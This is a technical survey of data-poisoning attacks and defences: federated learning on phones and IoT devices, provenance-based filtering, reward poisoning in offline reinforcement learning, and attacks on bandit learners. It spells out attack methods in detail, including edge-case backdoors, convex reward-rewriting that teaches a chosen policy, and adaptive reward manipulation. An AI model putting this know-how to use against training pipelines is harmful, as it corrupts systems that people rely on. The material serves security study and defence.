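"Back to the Drawing Board" estimates that in practice an attacker could poison the data of up to 0.1 per cent of devices, or control the software of up to 0.01 per cent. For Gboard, that would still be a million phones in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Buying 100,000 phones at about $25 each and breaking into their software would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to hide from Android's security services and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do this could make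 money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. The estimates come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from measurements. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems from the inside but also had an interest in the answer.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested availability attacks at these shares. The largest test divided handwritten characters among 34,000 simulated devices, and the server sampled 50 of them per round. With plain averaging, false labels on 0.1 per cent of the devices lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points according to the paper's results section, or 2 according to its introduction. Altered software on 0.01 per cent lowered it by about 2 points according to the results section, or 10 according to the introduction. With norm bounding, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, no attack lowered accuracy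 by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets. They conclude that norm bounding, which takes hardly more computing than a plain average, is enough.

Limiting how much data each device may contribute also helped. The strongest data-poisoning attacks had used 20,000 falsely labelled characters per device, whereas an honest device had about 20. The training software on the device can enforce this limit, and an attacker who controls only the inputs can't switch it off.

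The results for the robust rules are convincing for this kind of attack, but those for the plain average are weaker than they look, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. At a share of 0.01 per cent, the server picks one of the attacker's devices only about once in 200 rounds, and training lasted 500 rounds. If a huge update ruined the model in round 200, the reported figure could still be the accuracy from round 199. They also call a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 significant for a real service when explaining why availability attacks matter, but call a loss of 5 points very low when reporting their own results.

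Most importantly, they did not test targeted attacks or backdoors, so their experiments don't address Nguyen and colleagues' work. They themselves note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. This makes sense, because honest devices have no examples of the one strange kind of traffic a backdoor attacker wants the model to accept, so their data does little to counteract the attack. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy in general has to work against what the model learns from all the honest devices. Zhang and colleagues describe "edge-case" backdoors, which exploit this difference by targeting inputs that rarely appear in anyone's data.

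*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) fits this explanation. It found that poisoning the data of up to 5 per cent of participants had a negligible effect on a threat detector's overall accuracy. Even poisoning 40 per cent of participants did little harm when a realistic share of each one's data, such as a quarter, was false. Nguyen and colleagues needed half as many participants to make their detector miss Mirai, although the two studies used different data and models.

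Still, 20 per cent of gateways is 200 times the 0.1 per cent that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Nguyen and colleagues also describe every gateway as taking part in every round. If only a sample took part each time and attackers controlled 0.1 per cent of gateways, many rounds would include no attacker, and honest updates might undo the poison during those rounds, but neither study tested this.

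### Cameras are not phones

The estimate of 0.1 per cent is based mainly on what it takes to attack phones, but household devices often have poor security and no updates. DÏoT also trains a separate model for each type of device, so an attacker needs to control only a share of the homes that have, say, a particular weather station. A single flaw in the station's software could expose most of those homes. The argument about money also changes, because a criminal who already runs a network of hijacked cameras has a good reason to keep detectors from recognising its traffic.

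An attacker who has already infected a fifth of the homes did so without poisoning the model, which limits how useful poisoning is. It is more useful to someone who wants to spread to the remaining homes, or who infected the devices before their owners installed the detector.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, calculated what an attacker would have to pay if the operator doesn't check who takes part. Houmansadr also co-wrote the study with the low estimates. The paper assumes that the attacker buys hijacked cameras or routers for $1 each and that only 1 in 100 has the target application and real data, so 100 genuine participants cost $10,000. But the attacker can install the application on the other devices and fill them with invented data. In a hybrid attack, a few genuine devices supply real images, and an image generator trained on those images produces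 data for the rest.

The test used CIFAR10, 1,000 clients and the median rule, with attackers who controlled the software. When 20 per cent of the participants were malicious, an attack with 200 genuine devices, which would have cost $20,000, reduced accuracy to 10.6 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten classes. A hybrid attack with 3 genuine devices and 247 invented ones reduced it to 11.7 per cent for $300. At the same prices, an attacker would need about $250,000 to make up 20 per cent of the participants in a system with a million honest devices.

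Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded such attacks by assuming that a serious operator keeps out fake participants. Both studies may be right about their own setting. Google can check whether a request comes from a genuine Android phone, while a small camera maker may accept anything that uses the right protocol. Mozaffari and colleagues also left the plain average out of their results, because even one malicious client can bring the resulting model's accuracy close to random guessing. This is hard to reconcile with Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that the plain average is highly robust in practice.

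Later papers assume different shares of malicious devices. *BadSampler* (2024) calls up to 10 per cent practical for data poisoning, 100 times the earlier estimate. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) tests backdoors at 1 to 10 per cent and has the server sample attackers and honest devices in the same way, which is closer to real use. *XFED* (2026) tests 1 to 30 per cent of 10,000 clients, with 100 sampled per round, while *SecureDyn-FL* uses an attack rate of 50 per cent. Knowing that a defence works at 50 per cent does little to help a developer judge whether the operator needs it.

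### Tests on physical devices

Almost all these devices are simulated, and recent hardware tests are small. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) used ten Raspberry Pi computers and a separate group of eight NVIDIA Jetson boards, one of which acted as the server. Another Raspberry Pi scanned the wireless network and sent forged messages that disconnected devices, the first stage of an attack that leads to impersonating them. An attacker who can impersonate a device can send any update in its name without breaking into it. The forged messages worked because the network did not use 802.11w, a protection that several IoT platforms still only partly support.

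*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) tests remote attestation, a defence in which a device proves to the server that it is running the approved software. The test used 100 clients, run on one server and three Raspberry Pi boards. Attestation could stop an attacker from replacing the training program or multiplying an update by 1,000. It would presumably not stop the attack on DÏoT, where every gateway runs the correct software on false traffic.

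### Tracing raw data to the device that sent it

Many IoT systems send their measurements to a central server instead of using federated learning. This gives up some privacy, but the server can then examine the data and record where each item came from. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a defence that uses this record, a variant of RONI that tests all the data from one source together instead of one example at a time.

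In one example, a regulator places sensors around factories to learn how emissions affect air quality. A factory manager can release a harmful chemical next to a sensor on days when the air is expected to be good. The model may then fail to connect the chemical with bad air. The manager can manipulate the sensor's readings but can't make them appear to come from another sensor, because each sensor signs its data with a key derived from physical features of its chip.

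The server groups the data by source, such as a sensor or a factory, and discards a whole group if training without it makes the model clearly more accurate on data the server trusts. To decide how large an improvement must be, the server first measures how much accuracy changes when it leaves out groups of honest data. When there are very many sources, one group hardly affects the model, so Baracaldo and colleagues suggest testing each group with only 10 to 20 others, chosen at random.

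In a simulation with ten devices, 100 examples from each and 300 trusted examples, the defence improved accuracy even when seven of the ten devices sent poisoned data. A median would fail with so many attackers, but this server can use the trusted examples to tell which group is honest. In a similar test with two poisoned devices and ten honest ones, the defence needed at least 100 trusted examples to help at all.

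Without trusted data, the server has to test each group against data from the other sources, so that a device can't affect its own evaluation. This defence helped when less than 25 per cent of the data was false, but at 25 per cent or more it worked no better than having no defence.

Two devices can also help each other avoid detection. In one simulation, the correct boundary between two classes was at 0, and false data from devices A and B moved it to 4.54. A's examples lay at 5 and caused most of this shift, while B's lay at 2.5, between the correct boundary and the false one. When the server removed A, the boundary moved back towards 0 and the model began to disagree with B's false labels, which counted as errors. Measured accuracy fell from 89 to 78 per cent, so A looked honest. The server could still catch B, and Baracaldo and colleagues recommend checking all the cleared devices again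 whenever it finds a poisoned one. For 1,000 devices, this could mean up to a million comparisons instead of a thousand.

Devices should be grouped according to how an attacker could get in. Grouping by site works well against a factory manager who can reach only the sensors at one site. If an attacker exploits a flaw shared by thousands of cameras, each camera may send too little poison for a test of single devices to detect. The record of origin can include the firmware version, so the server could test all cameras with the same version together. But if it then discards the group, it also loses the clean data from every other home with that camera.

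## An agent trained on a log with altered rewards

In reinforcement learning, each action affects the situation the agent faces next, so an attacker can try to teach the agent a whole policy instead of a few wrong answers. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can do this by changing only the rewards in a stored log.

### The value of an action

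Researchers usually model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

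The Q value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and makes the best choices afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$. $V(s')$ is the value of the next state $s'$, which is the highest Q value of any action there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of that value over the possible next states. In each state, the best policy takes the action with the highest Q value.

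Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two states, A and B. In either state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always stays collects $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, so the Q value of staying is 10. An agent that moves gets no reward now but can collect 10 by staying from the next step on, so the Q value of moving is $0.9\times 10=9$, and the best policy is to stay.

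### Learning from old records

A hospital can't let an agent learn by trying out treatments on patients, but it can train the agent on records of how doctors treated earlier patients. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) give this example of learning from a fixed log in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers call this method batch or offline reinforcement learning. Each record in the log contains a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state.

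The simplest learner that Ma and colleagues attacked keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. For each entry, it averages the recorded rewards and counts how often each state came next. It then calculates the policy that would be best if these estimates were correct. This method requires a small number of states and actions, and a log that contains every combination at least once, which takes only four records in the two-state example.

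### The cheapest change that teaches a chosen policy

The attacker has the whole log and knows how the learner works. He or she can set any reward in the log to any number, but leaves the states and actions alone. The aim is to make the learner adopt a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ with as little change to the rewards as possible. If $r^0$ is the list of original rewards and $r$ the list of altered ones, the attacker solves

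$$\min_{r,\,\hat R,\,Q}\ \|r-r^0\|_{\alpha}$$

subject to three conditions:

- $\hat R(s,a)$ is the average of the altered rewards recorded for action $a$ in state $s$;
- $Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[Q(s',\pi^{\dagger}(s'))\big]$, where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ averages over the next states with the learner's estimates of the transition probabilities;
- $Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon$ for every state and every action other than the target's.

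The number $\alpha$ sets how the attacker measures the change. With $\alpha=1$, the measure is the sum of the absolute changes. With $\alpha=2$, it is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The margin $\varepsilon$ makes the target policy the only optimal one, so the learner doesn't have to break a tie.

Poisoning is usually hard to plan because the attacker's optimization problem contains the victim's. Here the victim's problem reduces to linear conditions. The equation for Q values normally contains a maximum over actions, which isn't linear, but the attacker already knows which action should have the highest Q value in each state. The second condition therefore uses the target action's Q value in place of the maximum, and the third ensures that it is the maximum. Because the conditions are linear and the objective is convex for any $\alpha\ge 1$, the problem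 is convex. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, and standard software can find the attack that minimizes the objective.

A solution always exists for this kind of learner, and the attacker can find one by working backwards from the desired Q values. Suppose the target action should have a Q value of $\varepsilon$ in every state and all other actions a Q value of 0. The equation then gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for the target action and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for the others. The attacker writes these rewards into the log, and the learner adopts the target policy.

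### The two-state attack by hand

Suppose the attacker wants the two-state agent to move at every step, with a margin of 1. The construction above sets the reward for moving to 0.1 and for staying to −0.9. This works, but the total change is about 2.69 in the Euclidean norm. The smallest change that works is to swap the rewards, so that the reward is 1 for moving and 0 for staying. Moving then has a Q value of 10 and staying has 9. The swap changes four rewards by 1 each, so the total change is $\sqrt{4}=2$.

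No smaller change to the rewards, measured by the Euclidean norm, achieves this margin. Since both states have the same value, the difference between the two Q values in each state equals the difference between the two rewards. The reward for moving starts 1 below the other reward and has to end 1 above it, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 2 in each state. The norm is lowest if the attacker splits this shift evenly between the two rewards. A margin close to 0 would require a norm of only about 1, half as much.

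Ma and colleagues also give bounds on the cost of the cheapest attack:

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,n_{\min}^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \text{cost}\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,T^{1/\alpha}$$

$T$ is the number of records, and $n_{\min}$ is the number of records for the rarest combination of state and action. $\Delta$ is the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. In the example, $\Delta=10-9+1=2$, $n_{\min}=1$ and $T=4$, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The required change to the rewards has size 2, which lies between the bounds, but they are too far apart to predict it. They are more useful for showing that the required change grows in proportion to $\Delta$, which anyone with the clean log can calculate in advance. The log's owner could also calculate $\Delta$ to find which bad policies an attacker could teach with small changes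 to the rewards.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. An attacker who lowers all four rewards by 1 also makes a change of size 2, but the Q value of staying is still higher, 0 against −1. Such changes leave the best policy the same, so engineers sometimes use them to speed up learning, a technique called reward shaping.

### Two grids and a vehicle

In the two-state example, the change to the rewards has a larger Euclidean norm than the rewards themselves, whose norm is 1.41. In Ma and colleagues' larger simulations, changes that were smaller relative to the rewards were enough.

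In one of them, an agent walks through a grid to a goal. The reward is −1 for entering a white cell, −10 for entering a grey cell, and 2 for reaching the goal. The best route goes around the grey cells, but the attacker wants the agent to take a shorter route through two of them. Another grid has two goals, with rewards of 1 and 2, and every step has a reward of −1. The nearer goal is the better choice, but the attacker wants the agent to walk to the farther one.

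The vehicle is a point with a position and a velocity in two dimensions, and the agent chooses the force to apply at each step. The log contains 400 records of random driving. An agent trained on the unaltered log drives the vehicle to the origin, but the attacker wants the vehicle to stop at (0, 1).

| Task | Change to the rewards | Original rewards | Change as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 2 | 1.41 | 141% |
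| Grid with costly cells | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% |
| Grid with two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3% |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.6% |

Every attack succeeded. The vehicle's rewards were typically about 5.6 in size, and the attacker changed them by about 0.04. All the figures are Euclidean norms.

The vehicle's position and velocity can take any value, so its agent is a linear quadratic regulator rather than a table. This standard controller assumes the cost is a quadratic formula of state and force, and its policy is always a linear formula. The attack left the policy almost unchanged except for an added constant vertical force of 1.35. The vertical force on a vehicle at rest at height $y$ is therefore about $-1.35y+1.35$, which is zero at $y=1$ instead of at the origin.

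An attacker who minimises the total size of the changes instead of their Euclidean norm can leave most records alone. Altering 10 of 400 rewards was enough for the vehicle, and altering one was enough for the grid with penalty cells. In the grid, the attacker raised the reward for "go up" in the goal cell by 3.27, although this action leaves the agent where it is. The agent can repeat the action forever, which is worth 32.7 at a discount factor of 0.9. Each step of delay in reaching the goal reduces this value by a tenth, so the agent does better by taking the shortcut through the grey cells, despite the penalty.

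### Why such small changes work

The attacker only has to reverse the order of the Q values, which can be close even when the rewards are far apart. In the two-state example, staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0, yet the Q values differ by only a tenth. Small changes to the rewards also add up when the agent can collect them repeatedly. At a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 0.1 at every step is worth as much as a single reward of 1 now.

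The attack is even easier because the vehicle's controller fits one formula with few coefficients to all 400 records. Random errors of 0.04 would mostly cancel out, but the attacker chooses changes that all shift the formula in the same direction.

A longer log doesn't protect the learner by itself. If the two-state log had 100 copies of each record, the attacker could make the same change to every copy, and the change would be just as large relative to the original rewards. The attacker could instead change one copy by 100 times as much, since the learner only uses the average. A range check would stop the second method but not the first.

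### What the simulations leave out

This attacker can read the complete log and rewrite any reward in it, and knows how the learner estimates the transition probabilities. Few outsiders would have this much access and knowledge. An attacker who knew less would have to guess the Q values and add a larger margin in case the guess was wrong.

Ma and colleagues measure how inconspicuous an attack is by the size of the change, but they did not test whether anyone would notice it. A person who knows that the task ends at the goal might wonder why one action there has a reward of 3.27. In many projects, engineers also write the reward formula, so they could recompute each reward from the recorded state and action and find every discrepancy. The attack is more plausible when the rewards come from outside the project, as with patients' outcomes or users' ratings.

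Testing the trained agent could also expose the attack, since a vehicle that stops in the wrong place would fail its first trial. An attacker would do better with a policy that passes the tests the developer is likely to run, but the experiments included no such tests.

### Policies that no reward can teach

The guarantee that some change of rewards always works depends on the table having a separate entry for every combination of state and action. Larger systems use formulas that share parameters between actions, so raising the value of one action also changes the values of others.

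Suppose a controller can heat at level 1, 2 or 3 and estimates the value of each level with a straight line. A straight line is highest at one end unless it is flat, so level 2 can never be the only best choice, whatever rewards the attacker writes into the log. The vehicle's controller has a similar limit. It can only learn policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost, so Ma and colleagues had to choose their target policy from among these.

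*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether an attacker can teach an agent a target policy with little total change to its rewards. The test applies when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. It is another convex problem, which looks for rewards that put the target policy ahead of every alternative by a positive margin while leaving the rewards for the target's own actions unchanged. If there are none, no attack with little total change can teach that policy, even to an agent without defences. The analysis covers agents that learn while acting, where the attacker alters rewards as they arrive and each alteration adds to the total.

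### Planning for the worst original rewards

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes an attacker who makes the target policy better than every alternative by a fixed margin, with the smallest possible change to the rewards, measured by Euclidean distance. This attacker stops as soon as the margin is reached, so any alternative that the attack made worse ends up exactly one margin below the target. A defender who suspects an attack can use this to work out which original rewards might have led to the altered log.

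Suppose a heating controller makes a single decision. The log gives a reward of 0.6 for burning fuel and 0.5 for waiting, and the defender believes that an attacker would use a margin of 0.1. The log may be unaltered, but the original rewards could also have been 0.3 for burning fuel and 0.8 for waiting. In that case, the smallest change that puts burning ahead by 0.1 is to raise the first reward by 0.3 and lower the second by 0.3. In general, the original rewards could have been $0.6-x$ for burning fuel and $0.5+x$ for waiting, for any $x\ge 0$.

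A controller that always burns fuel earns $0.6-x$, which can be arbitrarily low. One that chooses by tossing a coin earns 0.55 on average, whatever $x$ is, and no other policy has a better worst case. Compared with trusting the log, tossing a coin earns 0.05 less if the log is unaltered and 0.25 more if the original rewards were 0.3 and 0.8.

For a full decision process, the defender solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \rho^{\pi}(R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R=\mathcal{A}(R,\pi^{\dagger},\varepsilon)$$

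Here $\rho^{\pi}(R)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R$, and the constraint keeps only those rewards that the attack $\mathcal{A}$ would have turned into the observed rewards $\hat R$. Banihashem and colleagues show that this problem can be solved efficiently as one with linear constraints. They also prove that the resulting policy scores at least as well under the original rewards as under the altered ones. The agent can calculate its score under the altered rewards, which gives a lower bound on its score under the original ones.

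One test of the defence used a chain of four states where the agent can go left or right. Under the original rewards, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defence's policy 0.03, so the defence recovered more than half of the score lost to the attack. (The paper's caption seems to have swapped −0.42 with 0.11, the score of the attacker's policy under the altered rewards.) The defence also improved the agent's score in a navigation task and in a version of the grid with cells that carry a penalty.

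All this depends on the margin the defender assumes. If the attacker uses a larger one, the defender concludes that the log is honest and adopts the attacker's policy. In the heating example, a defender who expected a margin of at most 0.05 would see a gap of 0.1 and burn fuel. But a defender who allows for very large margins will also distrust honest logs. To get a larger margin, the attacker has to change the rewards more. Banihashem and colleagues leave open which margins the two sides would choose if each tried to anticipate the other.

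Random noise in the altered rewards also weakened the defence, because some alternatives were then no longer exactly one margin below the target. An attacker could presumably add noise deliberately. In some cases the defence does worse than the attacker's policy, because it maximises the worst possible score rather than the improvement over that policy.

### Deep networks that stay close to the log

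When there are too many states for a table, agents use neural networks to estimate Q values. A network can badly overestimate the value of an action that isn't in the log, and an agent learning offline can't correct the error by trying the action. Modern algorithms are therefore pessimistic, which means they prefer behaviour the log covers well. Xu and colleagues object that Ma and colleagues' attack assumes the learner finds the best policy overall, which these algorithms don't do.

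Pessimism, which keeps an agent close to the behavior in its log, can protect it from false rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that on many benchmark datasets, agents learned good and safe policies even when the rewards were all zero or all had the wrong sign. For example, if a log contains mostly competent driving, an agent that stays close to it will drive competently whatever the rewards are.

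Xu and colleagues tested an attack on such agents that requires the whole log but not knowledge of the victim's algorithm. The attacker trains a policy on the log with all the rewards inverted, which yields a bad policy that the log covers, and also trains several good policies. The attacker then raises the rewards for actions close to those the bad policy would take and lowers the rewards for actions close to those the good policies would take. The total change to the rewards was limited to the amount needed to invert a random 30 per cent of them.

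The table shows the scores of simulated robots after training. "Medium" data come from a moderately good policy, and "replay" data are the records stored while such a policy was learning.

| Robot and data | Honest rewards | 30% inverted at random | Targeted changes | All inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
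| HalfCheetah, replay | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D, replay | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

Inverting randomly chosen rewards did little harm except in the last row. The targeted attack usually did more harm, but the agent lost more than half its score in only two cases. The last column shows that pessimism does not protect agents in general. Only the Walker2D agent trained on data from a single policy kept most of its score when all the rewards were inverted. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation, because a log from one policy contains little bad behaviour for the agent to copy.

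The attacker in these tests had to change the data far more than the one who diverted the vehicle, and achieved less. This attacker could alter a single reward by up to twice the largest reward in the log, but this lowered the agent's score without letting the attacker choose the policy it learned. The difference comes partly from the attacker's ignorance of the algorithm and partly from pessimism.

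### Changing states and actions instead of rewards

A pessimistic agent relies on the log to show which behaviour is safe, so an attacker may achieve more by changing the recorded behaviour than by changing the rewards. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this by removing rare behaviour, such as the turns in a driving log that mostly records driving straight ahead. Their attacker sorts short sequences of states and actions into patterns, finds the rarest patterns, and slightly changes the numbers in those sequences until they resemble common ones. The agent then has few examples of the situations that were already hardest to learn.

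The attack altered 1 per cent of the data, changing values by at most 5 per cent of their original size. Across three simulated robots and a driving simulator, the agents' rewards fell by 83 per cent on average. They fell by 90 per cent when the attacker sorted the sequences using features from a network trained on the clean log. An attacker who could see only 1 per cent of the data still reduced a Walker2D agent's rewards by 70 per cent, and a common anomaly detector failed to find the altered records.

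These results need independent confirmation. The attack was nearly as damaging to behaviour cloning, which imitates the actions in the log. It is hard to see why an imitator would lose 86 per cent of its reward on Walker2D when 99 per cent of its examples are unchanged and the rest are only slightly changed.

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) instead concentrates the changes on records where the reward plus the discounted value of the next state differs most from the agent's Q value. Three algorithms had maximum losses of 82 to 85 per cent of their reward on Walker2D, while a fourth, IQL, lost at most 33 per cent. The damage may therefore depend heavily on the algorithm. The paper is an unreviewed technical report and reports no test of its claim that the changes evade detection.

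### Guarantees for a limited number of altered records

Detectors have to recognise an attack, but a certified defence limits the damage from any attack within a stated budget. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise during training so that a few records can't change the resulting policy much. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for keeping a model from revealing any one person's data. If $J$ is the expected total reward after noisy training on clean data, and $\tilde J$ the same quantity after poisoning, then

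$$\tilde J\ \ge\ e^{-\kappa}\,(J-b\,\delta)$$

The constant $b$ is the highest possible total reward, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for unlucky draws of the noise. The parameter $\kappa$ grows with the number of records the attacker can alter. When $\kappa=0.7$ and $\delta$ is negligible, the agent keeps about half its reward.

Liu and colleagues report that their method can limit the loss to 50 per cent with up to 7 per cent of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for an earlier method called COPA. A 7 per cent limit would cover an attack on 1 per cent of the records. But the guarantee is relative to what noisy training achieves on clean data, and noise usually lowers performance, so a developer who uses the method will usually get a worse agent even if nobody attacks.

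The budget also has to match how the attacker interferes. Editing a finished log changes only the edited records, but altering one action while the data are being collected can change every later state in the same run. Liu and colleagues therefore count altered records in the first case and altered runs in the second, with a separate guarantee for each.

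## An agent whose rewards are altered while it learns

A news site can let a learning agent choose which article to show each visitor. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, and it updates its estimates after every visit. Anyone with a bot can alter some of these rewards by faking clicks.

An attacker who alters a live agent's rewards has to decide on each change as the reward arrives and can't revise it later, whereas an attacker with a finished log can edit any reward in any order. But a live agent gathers its own data, so each change also affects which data it gathers next. If a few false rewards make an article look unpopular, the agent stops showing it and gets little more evidence of how much readers like it. The attacker may also have to keep interfering for as long as the agent runs, so researchers usually measure the total change to the rewards over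 time.

### Choosing among options with unknown pay-offs

The simplest learner of this kind faces a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Each choice earns a reward but doesn't affect the next situation. The learner has to try every option often enough to compare them, while mostly using the one that looks best. An "epsilon-greedy" learner picks the option with the highest average reward so far, except in a small share of rounds, when it picks at random. The UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm adds a bonus to the average reward of options it has rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest total.

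Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who sees each choice and its true reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pick a worse option, the target, almost every time. He or she never touches the target's rewards. Whenever the learner tries another option $i$, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to ensure that

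$$\hat\mu_i\ \le\ \hat\mu_K-2\beta(N_K)$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average altered reward of the option just tried, and $\hat\mu_K$ is the average reward of the target. The attacker doesn't know the true averages either, and the target's average so far may be higher than its true average, so the formula includes a safety margin $\beta$. $N_K$ is the number of times the learner has picked the target, and the margin shrinks as $N_K$ grows.

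The total change the attacker must make to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Suppose there are two options and the learner picks at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. In 10,000 rounds it makes about ten random picks, and about five of them fall on the option that isn't the target. The attacker has to act only in those rounds, and over 100,000 rounds there are only about six of them.

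In a simulation with two options whose rewards averaged 0.1 and 0, the epsilon-greedy learner picked the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without the attack. A UCB learner under attack picked the worse option in all but 2 of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Jun and colleagues call these toy experiments, and they did not test a real recommender.

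A bot that only adds clicks can't use this method, because it can't erase a real reader's click on a rival article. It has to make the target look better instead. Jun and colleagues point out that the total change it must make to the rewards then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because a successful attack makes the agent show the target almost all the time. With a gap of 0.1 between two click rates, the attacker would have to add more than 1,000 clicks in 10,000 showings. Visiting the site and ignoring the rival articles would do little, because the agent decides which article each visitor sees and one missing click barely lowers an average.

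The attacker whose total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically is therefore someone inside the system. Jun and colleagues consider large services that record choices and rewards in different places and combine them later, where an intruder could alter the rewards before they are combined. They also don't limit the size of a change. Against UCB, the attacker makes a large change near the beginning, which might be impossible if every reward has to be 0 or 1.

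A later paper by Liu and Shroff, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020), presents an attack that works without knowing which bandit algorithm the victim uses. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that algorithms designed for rewards that an opponent may choose can also be attacked. These algorithms are designed only to do well on the rewards they observe, and the attacker can alter those rewards so that the target appears to be the best option. The paper proves that the average amount by which the attacker changes the reward per round falls towards zero.

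Some algorithms resist altered rewards. Jun and colleagues mention a randomised one by Lykouris and co-workers, designed for an attacker who has to prepare a change for every option before the learner chooses. The attacker in Jun and colleagues' work sees the choice first, so that defence doesn't necessarily work against their attack.

### How large a change has to be

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on full reinforcement learning rather than bandits. The attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q values and adjusts one entry after each step. The attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and can read the current table at every step.

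If the attacker raises every reward by $\Delta$, every Q value rises by $\Delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. No sequence of permitted changes can do more than that in the long run. At worst, the attacker lowers the best action's value by this amount and raises another's by the same amount. The agent therefore still learns the best policy in the end if

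$$\Delta<\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\times(\text{smallest gap between the best and second-best Q values in any state})$$

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the attacker can force a target policy if

$$\Delta>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\times(\text{largest gap the attacker has to reverse})$$

In the two-state example from the stored log, staying had a Q value of 10 and moving had 9, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent is safe if no reward can change by more than 0.05, and an attacker who can change each by more than 0.95 can teach it to move at every step. The proofs don't settle what happens between these limits. An attacker who always changes a given action's reward by the same amount needs just over 0.5, because the rewards for staying and moving differ by 1 and the attacker can lower the first and raise the second.

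Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is clearly better than the others. Multiplying all rewards by ten would widen the gaps, but would help only if the attacker's limit didn't grow with them. An agent that looks far ahead is harder to protect, because a discount factor close to 1 makes the safe limit very small.

### Leading the agent to the right place

Above the upper limit, an attack can still be slow. A fixed attack always makes the same change for a given state and action, so the attacker has to wait until the agent happens to try every action in every state. For example, suppose an agent in a row of cells prefers to go left, but picks one of the two directions at random in a tenth of its steps. It goes right with probability 0.05, so the chance of four consecutive steps to the right is 1 in 160,000. In the worst case, the waiting time grows exponentially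 with the number of states.

An adaptive attacker looks at the agent's current Q values before each change to the rewards. To teach the agent a bad action in a particular state, the attacker rewards steps that lead towards that state, then teaches the action once the agent gets there. The attacker starts with the state farthest from the agent's starting point and works through the nearer ones, without undoing what the agent has already learned.

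The test environment was a row of five cells. Each step had a reward of −0.1, and the goal at the right end had a reward of 1. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall whenever it reached the left end. Each figure in the table is an average over 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 steps.

| Attack | Largest change per step | Steps before or without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
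| Adaptive | 1 | 30 |
| Adaptive, refined by a learning program | 1 | 13 |

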